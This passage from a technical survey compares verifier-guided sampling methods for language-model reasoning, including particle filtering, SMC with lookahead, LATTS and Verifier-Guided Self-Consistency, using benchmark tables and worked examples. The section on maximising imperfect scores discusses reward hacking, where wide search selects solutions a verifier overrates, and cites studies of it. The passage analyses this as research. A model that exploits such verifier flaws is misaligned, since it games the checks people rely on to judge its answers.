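Feng and colleagues also tried other weights with Llemma. Step-correctness scores did not help, even though they lead to the right target with enough particles, because they don't measure how hard the remaining steps are. Values from a verifier trained on another model's completions worked better, and values trained for Llemma itself worked best. Taking the square root of the values also worked better than using them unchanged.

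*Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing verifier, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The paper's stated target is the base model conditioned on the verifier accepting every step, which is the chain-level target with a product of step scores. The pseudocode instead resamples each prefix with probability proportional to the exponential of its current score. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the highest-scoring prefix is at most about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as the lowest-scoring one.

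The published rule also does not divide by the old score, so earlier scores continue to count. Suppose one prefix scores 0.9 for nine steps and then falls to 0.1, while another scores 0.5 for nine steps and then rises to 0.9. If the base model finds them equally likely, the published rule favours the first by 16 to 1 over the ten rounds. Ratio weights would favour the second by 9 to 1.

The method still worked well in practice. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 with a budget of 64 chains. DVTS is a form of beam search that runs several independent searches to keep the solutions varied.

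| Base model | One greedy answer | Weighted best-of-64 | DVTS | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8 | 47.8 | 52.8 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9 | 59.0 | 65.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6 | 84.6 | 85.4 | 87.0 |

Puri and colleagues report that particle filtering needs 4 to 16 times less computation than DVTS for the same accuracy. The 16-fold saving comes from the larger Llama model, for which DVTS needed 128 chains to match the accuracy of eight particles. The advantage is much smaller for the Qwen models, which were already good at these problems. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, particle filtering solved one or two more than DVTS with each model.

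They also compared four ways of scoring a partial solution, on 100 of the problems. Having the verifier give one score to the whole partial solution worked better than using the product of the step scores, the lowest step score or the latest one. Only the product matches their stated target. Using the budget for repeated runs that each keep one chain from the previous run brought no clear benefit. Running several filters of 16 particles in parallel did better than running one large filter, possibly because the particles in a single filter come to share the same early steps.

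In *Sampling for Quality*, Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026) look ahead without training a value function. They run SMC with 16 particles and weight them by existing process reward models, or by unit tests for code. When resampling produces copies of a low-scoring particle, the program proposes a new last block of text for each copy. It then writes two short continuations of each version, old and new, to estimate how each is likely to turn out, and chooses between them with a Metropolis–Hastings rule. The table compares this method with SMC that uses the same rewards but does not look ahead. HumanEval is a set of Python programming problems.

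| Base model | MATH500, rewards only | MATH500, with lookahead | HumanEval, rewards only | HumanEval, with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.0 | 79.0 | 78.7 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 75.6 | 78.2 | 75.0 | 85.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 51.6 | 60.4 | 62.8 | 78.1 |

(The abstract gives 78.4% for the first model on MATH500.) Looking ahead takes extra computation, so the table alone doesn't show that it is the better use of a computation budget, but a separate test on 82 HumanEval problems does. SMC using only rewards stopped improving at 73% with about 16 particles, while the version with lookahead reached 94% at around 144,000 tokens per problem. Both versions used unit-test rewards, and unit tests also decide whether a HumanEval answer is correct, so these figures are not comparable with those of methods that cannot run tests.

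The two parts of this sampler target different distributions. SMC sharpens the base model's choice of each token, while Metropolis–Hastings sharpens the probability of the whole sequence. The program also applies Metropolis–Hastings only to low-scoring copies. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues separate the two targets deliberately, to save computation. As a result, the guarantees for SMC and Metropolis–Hastings do not carry over to the combination.

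## Whether closeness to the target improves accuracy

The total variation distance between a sampler and its target limits how much their accuracies can differ. If the distance is at most 0.1, the probability of any event, including a correct final answer, differs by at most 10 percentage points between them. But a sampler that closely matches an inaccurate target will also be inaccurate, and a sampler that doesn't match its target can be more accurate than one that does. The main tests of LATTS and Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency measured accuracy and computation, not distance from the target.

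### LATTS on MATH500 and AIME

Uscidda and colleagues used Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters as base models and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the verifier. They compared methods by accuracy and by the average number of tokens generated per problem, including those in rejected steps. To use more computation, they generated up to 32 LATTS chains per problem and chose an answer by vote, weighting each chain's answer by the verifier's score for its last step. The baselines included majority voting, weighted voting and beam search.

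On MATH500, LATTS was the most accurate method at every token budget. With the 1-billion-parameter model, it matched the best result of beam search, the strongest baseline, using about one-fiftieth of the tokens. At 100,000 tokens per problem, the raw-score version of LATTS was about 15% ahead of beam search. On AIME, a harder benchmark tested with 90 problems and only the larger base model, LATTS with a threshold of 0.99 beat every baseline at every budget. LATTS also stayed ahead on MATH500 when a general-purpose model, Llama 3.1 70B, replaced the trained verifier, although its accuracy was slightly lower.

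These token counts leave out the verifier's computation, so they probably understate the advantage over beam search, which calls the verifier more often than LATTS does. A single LATTS chain with a threshold of 0.99 calls the verifier about 20 times per MATH500 problem, while the best beam search calls it about 80 times and generates a similar number of tokens.

The omission has the opposite effect on comparisons with larger models. With 32 chains and raw scores, the 1-billion-parameter model matched Llama 3.1 405B on MATH500 and beat Llama 3.1 70B by 5.1%. The 3-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o by 1.6%. The larger models used neither a verifier nor voting.

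By a rough estimate, the small model and its verifier together use more than three times as much compute as the 70B model that the small model beats. A model performs about two operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes. If each solution has 600 tokens, 32 solutions have 19,200, not counting rejected steps. The small model and the verifier have 8 billion parameters between them, so they need at least 307 trillion operations. One answer from the 70B model needs 84 trillion, and one from the 405B model needs 486 trillion. Rejected steps could bring the small model and verifier's total close to that of the 405B model.

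The verifier also contributes mathematical training that the Llama models lack. Anyone who can run it could instead run a mathematics model of the same size from the same Qwen family, which solved 79.6% of MATH500 with one greedy answer per problem in the particle-filtering experiments of Puri and colleagues.

### Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency on five benchmarks

Fadeeva and colleagues tested more kinds of reasoning, using MATH, OlympiadBench, ScienceQA (school science questions), CommonsenseQA, and Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth). The main experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen math model and the same 7-billion-parameter verifier as LATTS. Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency (VGSC in the tables) generated five chains with up to five candidates per step, and most baselines had a similar nominal budget.

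In the table, "step scores" measure correctness and "future scores" come from the trained predictor of success. Distinct leaf enumeration searches for 25 different likely solutions and then takes a weighted vote. Twisted SMC is the particle method from the previous section, with 25 particles. The table gives computation in trillions of operations per problem.

| Method | MATH (%) | ScienceQA (%) | Average of five (%) | Tokens | Computation |
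|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 70.6 | 56.0 | 47.9 | 587 | 2 |
| Majority vote of 25 | 76.5 | 63.4 | 56.2 | 14,778 | 45 |
| Weighted vote of 25 | 80.5 | 67.0 | 59.4 | 14,791 | 253 |
| Distinct leaf enumeration | 78.6 | 67.5 | 60.6 | 14,655 | 249 |
| Beam search, step scores | 77.4 | 44.8 | 46.0 | 19,837 | 339 |
| Beam search, future scores | 80.1 | 64.8 | 58.7 | 12,337 | 211 |
| Beam search with vote, step scores | 78.4 | 62.1 | 57.0 | 19,911 | 340 |
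| Beam search with vote, future scores | 79.0 | 66.6 | 60.7 | 12,639 | 217 |
| Twisted SMC | 78.7 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 15,045 | 288 |
| VGSC, α = 1 | 80.1 | 66.5 | 59.5 | 10,138 | 195 |
| VGSC, α = 5 | 81.2 | 70.1 | 61.9 | 13,839 | 265 |
| VGSC, α = 10 | 81.1 | 70.3 | 63.1 | 15,179 | 290 |
| VGSC, α = 20 | 80.6 | 69.6 | 62.5 | 16,093 | 308 |

With α = 10, the method is 2.4 points ahead of the best baseline on average. Guiding each step can help when every unguided solution is wrong, because a weighted vote can only choose among finished answers. In one OlympiadBench problem, a hexagon inscribed in a circle has four sides of length 6 and two other equal sides. All the unguided solutions were wrong. One assumed that the four sides of length 6 span half the circle, a step the verifier scored at 0.179. The guided sampler found the right length, 14/5.

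The computation estimated by Fadeeva and colleagues is lower than what their experiments used, because they assume that the step verifier and the future predictor share most of their layers. The experiments ran two separate 7-billion-parameter models, for which their formula would give about 470 trillion operations at α = 10 instead of 290 trillion. Even 290 trillion operations would be enough to generate about 160 solutions without a verifier, and the paper does not test majority voting with that many.

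The researchers repeated the tests with Llama 3.2 3B and Google's Gemma 3 4B as base models. They also replaced the verifier with ReProbe, a model of about 20 million parameters that reads the base model's internal states. The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks.

| Method | Llama 3B | Gemma 4B | Qwen 1.5B with ReProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 34.1 | 58.8 | 42.1 |
| Majority vote of 25 | 54.2 | 67.0 | 55.5 |
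| Weighted vote of 25 | 55.3 | 70.2 | 55.0 |
| Distinct leaf enumeration | 59.2 | 67.9 | 55.1 |
| Beam search with vote, future scores | 61.1 | 66.8 | 52.3 |
| Twisted SMC | 56.5 | 69.1 | 49.5 |
| VGSC, α = 1 | 60.8 | 70.3 | 53.7 |
| VGSC, α = 20 | 63.3 | 70.4 | 56.2 |

The best setting of α beat a weighted vote by 8.0 points with Llama, 3.7 with Qwen and 0.2 with Gemma. The advantage was smaller for the more accurate base models, but three models are too few to establish a trend. With Llama, the guided method also used more than twice as many tokens as the vote. With ReProbe, only α = 20 beat a plain majority vote. It was 0.7 points more accurate and used 27% fewer tokens, and such a small verifier adds almost no computation.

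### How much the exact target matters

Several of these results suggest that matching the intended target closely has little effect on accuracy.

Twisted SMC and Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency with α = 1 have the same stated target. Twisted SMC converges to it as the number of particles grows, while Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency has a bias that more proposals don't remove. Yet Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency was more accurate in all four set-ups, by 1.2 to 4.3 points. This does not prove that the sampler farther from the target was more accurate, because nobody measured either method's distance from it, and 25 particles may be too few for Twisted SMC to get close.

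The future predictor, which corrects the bias towards prefixes that are hard to finish, provides a more direct test. With α = 10, Fadeeva and colleagues reported accuracies of 61.8% with step scores alone, 62.4% with future scores alone and 63.1% with both. With α = 5, the figures were 61.0%, 57.5% and 61.9%. Adding the correction to the step scores raised accuracy by about one point, although the bias can be very large in theory.

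Even changing the formula for the weights made little difference. The mean of the scores does not correspond to the stated target, but using it gave an average accuracy of 63.3%, compared with 63.1% for the product. Using the lowest score gave 61.7%.

### The ceiling set by wrong acceptances

The verifier's mistakes limit accuracy even if the sampler is exact. Suppose 10% of a base model's solutions are correct, and the verifier passes 90% of the correct solutions and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 solutions, it passes 90 of the 100 correct ones and 90 of the 900 wrong ones, so a sample from the target is correct half the time. More proposals, particles or backtracking can bring a sampler closer to this target, but its accuracy then approaches 50%.

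If the verifier passed only 1% of wrong solutions, 9 of them would get through and accuracy would be 91%. In general, let $b$ be the base model's accuracy, $h$ the share of correct solutions that pass and $f$ the share of wrong ones that pass. The accuracy $a$ of an exact sampler satisfies

$$\frac{a}{1-a} = \frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{h}{f}.$$

The verifier multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $h/f$. In the first case this factor is 9, so the base model's odds of 1 to 9 become even. If the base model is right only 1% of the time, the same verifier gives 8% accuracy, and the one that accepts 1% of wrong solutions gives 48%. Wrong acceptances therefore matter much more on hard problems.

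A stricter threshold can raise the accuracy ceiling. Suppose it lowers the pass rates in the original example to 50% for correct solutions and 1% for wrong ones. Accuracy then rises from 50% to 85% because the target is better, not because the samples match the old target more closely. This takes more computation, since the average number of solutions needed per acceptance rises from 5.6 to 17.

Checking each step also raises the maximum achievable accuracy if the verifier has a separate chance to catch each mistake. Suppose a solution has ten steps, the base model gets each one right 80% of the time, and any mistake ruins the answer. The base model is then right 11% of the time. If the verifier passes 95% of right steps and 10% of wrong ones, an accepted step is right 97.4% of the time and the whole chain is right 77% of the time. If it passes only 1% of wrong steps, the chain is right 97%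 of the time. These figures assume that the verifier's errors on different steps are independent, which is optimistic if it misses the same kind of mistake throughout a problem.

Voting can exceed the maximum accuracy of a single sample. When half of the accepted solutions are correct, the correct answer wins easily if the wrong solutions give many different answers, but if they all give the same wrong answer, the vote is right only half the time.

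### Strict acceptance for one chain, looser acceptance for a vote

The effect of the threshold in LATTS depends on the number of chains. With one chain per problem, Uscidda and colleagues found that accuracy on MATH500 rose steadily as they raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99. Higher thresholds used more tokens because the verifier rejected more steps. With many chains, lower thresholds gave higher accuracy, and the raw-score rule was the most accurate at 128 chains. Removing the filter and only weighting the final votes did worse, even with many chains.

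Suppose a strict threshold gives the right answer 95% of the time on half of the problems. On the other half, the verifier accepts one common mistake, so the right answer appears only 35% of the time. A looser rule gives the right answer 60% of the time on every problem. With one chain, the strict rule is more accurate, averaging 65% against 60%. But with a vote over many chains, the looser rule gets almost every problem right, while the strict rule gets only half of them right.

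AIME was an exception, because the threshold of 0.99 remained best there at every budget. Uscidda and colleagues suggest that on hard problems, looser acceptance lets in small errors that ruin the final answer. Voting helps only if the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one, and the ceiling calculation shows why this is harder to achieve when the base model is usually wrong.

The power α in Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency also controls strictness. With Qwen and the large verifier, average accuracy rose by 3.6 points between α = 1 and α = 10, then fell slightly at α = 20. With Gemma, the four settings were within 0.7 points of each other. The paper's advice is inconsistent. In an appendix, the best values were around 3 to 5 on 100 problems from each of three benchmarks, but the limitations section recommends 10 to 20.

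The 3.6-point gain came from moving α away from 1, the value that gives the Bayesian posterior when the verifier is calibrated. As an earlier section showed, this can raise accuracy even when the scores are perfectly calibrated.

### A worse match with higher accuracy

*Reject, Resample, Repeat* compared accuracy with a measure of distance from the target on real mathematics problems. The experiments used a Qwen model with about a billion parameters, the same 7-billion-parameter verifier and 32 particles. The program resampled after blocks of up to 64 tokens on MATH500 and 128 on AIME. It cut each block at the last line break or punctuation mark, because the verifier often gave unreliable scores to text that stopped mid-sentence.

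The first test compared SMC with best-of-32. Both returned the solution that the verifier scored highest, but best-of-32 generated its solutions independently. Golowich and colleagues ran each method 100 times per problem to check whether a method with a better average still did worse on some problems. SMC did at least as well as best-of-32 on the vast majority of MATH500 problems and better on most AIME problems from 2024 and 2025.

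They then sharpened or softened the verifier's scores and measured the effect on ten MATH500 problems. This time the program returned a random particle instead of the best one. The target was the base model conditioned on a correct answer, and they estimated the chi-squared divergence between the true and estimated distributions over prefixes. The guarantee for SMC weakens as this divergence grows, but accuracy was often higher when the divergence was larger.

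A numerical example can show the same pattern. Suppose a base model writes three kinds of prefix. The first follows the usual correct approach, the second follows a rarer correct approach that the verifier underrates, and the third contains a mistake.

| Prefix | Base model | Chance of success | Verifier score | True target | With raw scores | With scores to the 4th power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
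| Usual approach | 30% | 90% | 0.8 | 69% | 52% | 94% |
| Rare approach | 10% | 90% | 0.4 | 23% | 9% | 2% |
| Mistake | 60% | 5% | 0.3 | 8% | 39% | 4% |

If the base model then finishes the solution without further guidance, it is right 57% of the time with raw scores and 87% with their fourth power. But the chi-squared divergence from the true target also rises, from 0.55 to 2.4. Nearly all of the increase comes from the rare approach, which has lost most of its probability. This does little harm to accuracy because the usual approach works just as well.

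Golowich and colleagues suspect a similar cause. Sharper scores remove more wrong partial solutions, but they can also remove some correct ones that the target includes. The evidence covers only ten problems and one kind of change to the scores.

Which distribution is closer to the target also depends on the measure of distance. In the example, the total variation distance, unlike the other measure, falls as accuracy rises, from 0.31 to 0.25. If every chain in the target is correct, a sampler within 0.1 of it in total variation distance must be right at least 90% of the time. But a program that always returns the same correct solution is perfectly accurate, even though its distance from a varied target is close to 1. Closeness is therefore enough for accuracy when the final weights are right, but it is not necessary. Golowich and colleagues conclude that a theory of accuracy should require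 a sampler to cover only part of the target.

### Maximising an imperfect score

If part of the target is enough, a program could just search for the solution with the highest score. This can fail because a wide search also finds the solutions that the verifier overrates most.

Suppose 60% of a base model's solutions are right and score 0.95, 39% are wrong and score 0.1, and 1% are wrong but score 0.99. The accuracy of each method is as follows:

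| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best of 5 | 94% |
| Best of 25 | 78% |
| Best of 100 | 37% |
| Exact sampling, α = 1 | 92% |
| Exact sampling, α = 20 | 96% |
| Exact sampling, α = 100 | 49% |

Choosing the highest-scoring of a few solutions does slightly better than sampling with raw scores, because it almost always removes the low-scoring mistakes. A wider search is more likely to include an overrated solution, which is then always chosen. Sampling with a fixed α does not get worse with more computation, but if α is very high, it favours overrated solutions as a wide search does.

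This pattern also occurs with real verifiers, as in the best-of-N experiment by Cobbe and colleagues. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proves that best-of-N can suffer from reward hacking when N is large. Fadeeva and colleagues cite two further studies. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) finds that beam search becomes overoptimistic when it maximises noisy scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) is about over-optimising imperfect rewards.

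Beam search declined similarly in their own tests. On 100 problems from each of three benchmarks, they increased the width, meaning both the number of chains and the number of candidates per step, from 1 to 8. Beam search remained competitive on MATH, which resembles the verifier's training data. With step scores, its accuracy began to fall at a width of about 5 on OlympiadBench and 3 on ScienceQA. Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency stayed among the best methods at nearly every budget and was comparatively stable when they added random noise to the scores, especially on ScienceQA.

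In the main experiment, beam search with step scores answered 44.8% of ScienceQA questions correctly, compared with 56.0% for a single unguided solution. A vote among the finished beams raised this to 62.1%, so much of the loss came from returning the top-scoring chain. One likely reason is that a chain can keep a high score by adding correct but useless steps, as in the sequence problem from the first section. A vote gives such a chain less weight. The effect of beam search also depends on the base model. With Gemma, the same search raised ScienceQA accuracy from 68.9% to 80.6%.

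Future scores can also be too high. In one problem, Hannah flips two coins and Otto flips five, and the task is to find the probability that Hannah gets more heads. A beam search guided by future scores correctly listed three cases but worked out the first case three times. The score still rose from 0.62 at the first step to 0.90. The guided sampler solved the problem in most of its chains.

Part of the sampler's advantage comes from keeping its chains different from each other. On 100 OlympiadBench problems, at least one of its chains was correct 52% of the time with α = 5, compared with 46% for beam search with future scores. Its chains also shared much less text than beam search's, with a diversity of 0.436 compared with 0.168, where 0 means identical chains. Unguided sampling had a diversity of 0.551.

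Maximising the score makes sense when the score is exactly what the user wants, for example when a program can check a proof or when the whole task is to pass a fixed set of tests. It also works with a perfect value function for correctness, because always choosing the prefix with the highest chance of success leads to a correct answer, as long as the algorithm can find the best next step.

A moderate amount of maximisation can work well even with imperfect scores. On MATH, beam search with future scores and Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency with α = 1 both reached 80.1% accuracy. Across all five benchmarks, beam search with a vote and future scores was 1.2 points better than Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency with α = 1 for Qwen and 0.3 points better for Llama. The sampler did better than this beam search only with higher values of α, which bring sampling closer to maximisation.

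Rohatgi and colleagues treat guided generation mainly as sampling, partly because earlier experiments suggest that sampling works better with imperfect verifiers. They also note that methods designed to maximise reward can get less reward than a sampler, even when the value function is exact. This can happen when answers earn partial credit. Suppose two openings are equally likely. The first always leads to a reward of 0.5, while the second leads to a reward of 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise to 0. Their values are 0.5 and 0.4, so a method that always picks the opening with the higher value gets 0.5. A method that samples from the target picks the second opening 44% of the time and then always finishes with a reward of 1, so it averages 0.72.

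The two approaches also combine well. VGB's average-case guarantee ensures that the sampler covers most of the target, but not that its output has a high reward. When only reward matters, Rohatgi and colleagues therefore suggest running the sampler several times and keeping the output with the highest reward. Choosing the best particle at the end of SMC works the same way. In both cases, the final selection depends on a verifier and can pick a solution that the verifier overrates.

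### Small models and short solutions

The base models in these experiments have between 1 and 4 billion parameters, and except in the ReProbe tests, the verifier is larger than the model it guides. The results therefore don't show whether a small verifier can improve a much stronger base model, and the small gain with Gemma is a reason for caution. A stronger model makes fewer obvious mistakes, so a weaker verifier might miss most of the remaining ones and reject correct steps it can't assess.

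Most of the problems are mathematical, and all have a short final answer that a program can check. Uscidda and colleagues acknowledge that LATTS needs a verifier that can judge intermediate steps, which is easier to find for mathematics than for many other subjects. In Fadeeva and colleagues' tests outside mathematics, a weak verifier could reduce accuracy. With ReProbe on CommonsenseQA, the best guided setting reached 45.1%, compared with 47.8% for a majority vote of 25.

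The solutions are also short. For the Qwen model, average length ranged from 3.0 steps on ScienceQA to 10.5 on Knights and Knaves. Many of the theoretical differences between methods grow with length, so these solutions may be too short to reveal them. A bias that changes the odds by a factor of 1.1 at each step changes them by a factor of 2.6 after ten steps but almost 14,000 after a hundred.

Models that reason at length may write a wrong step and correct it later. A verifier that rejects every wrong step would prevent these corrections, and a verifier trained only on steps up to the first mistake has not learned to score them. The experiments with LATTS and Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency did not test this case because they used ordinary instruction-tuned models.
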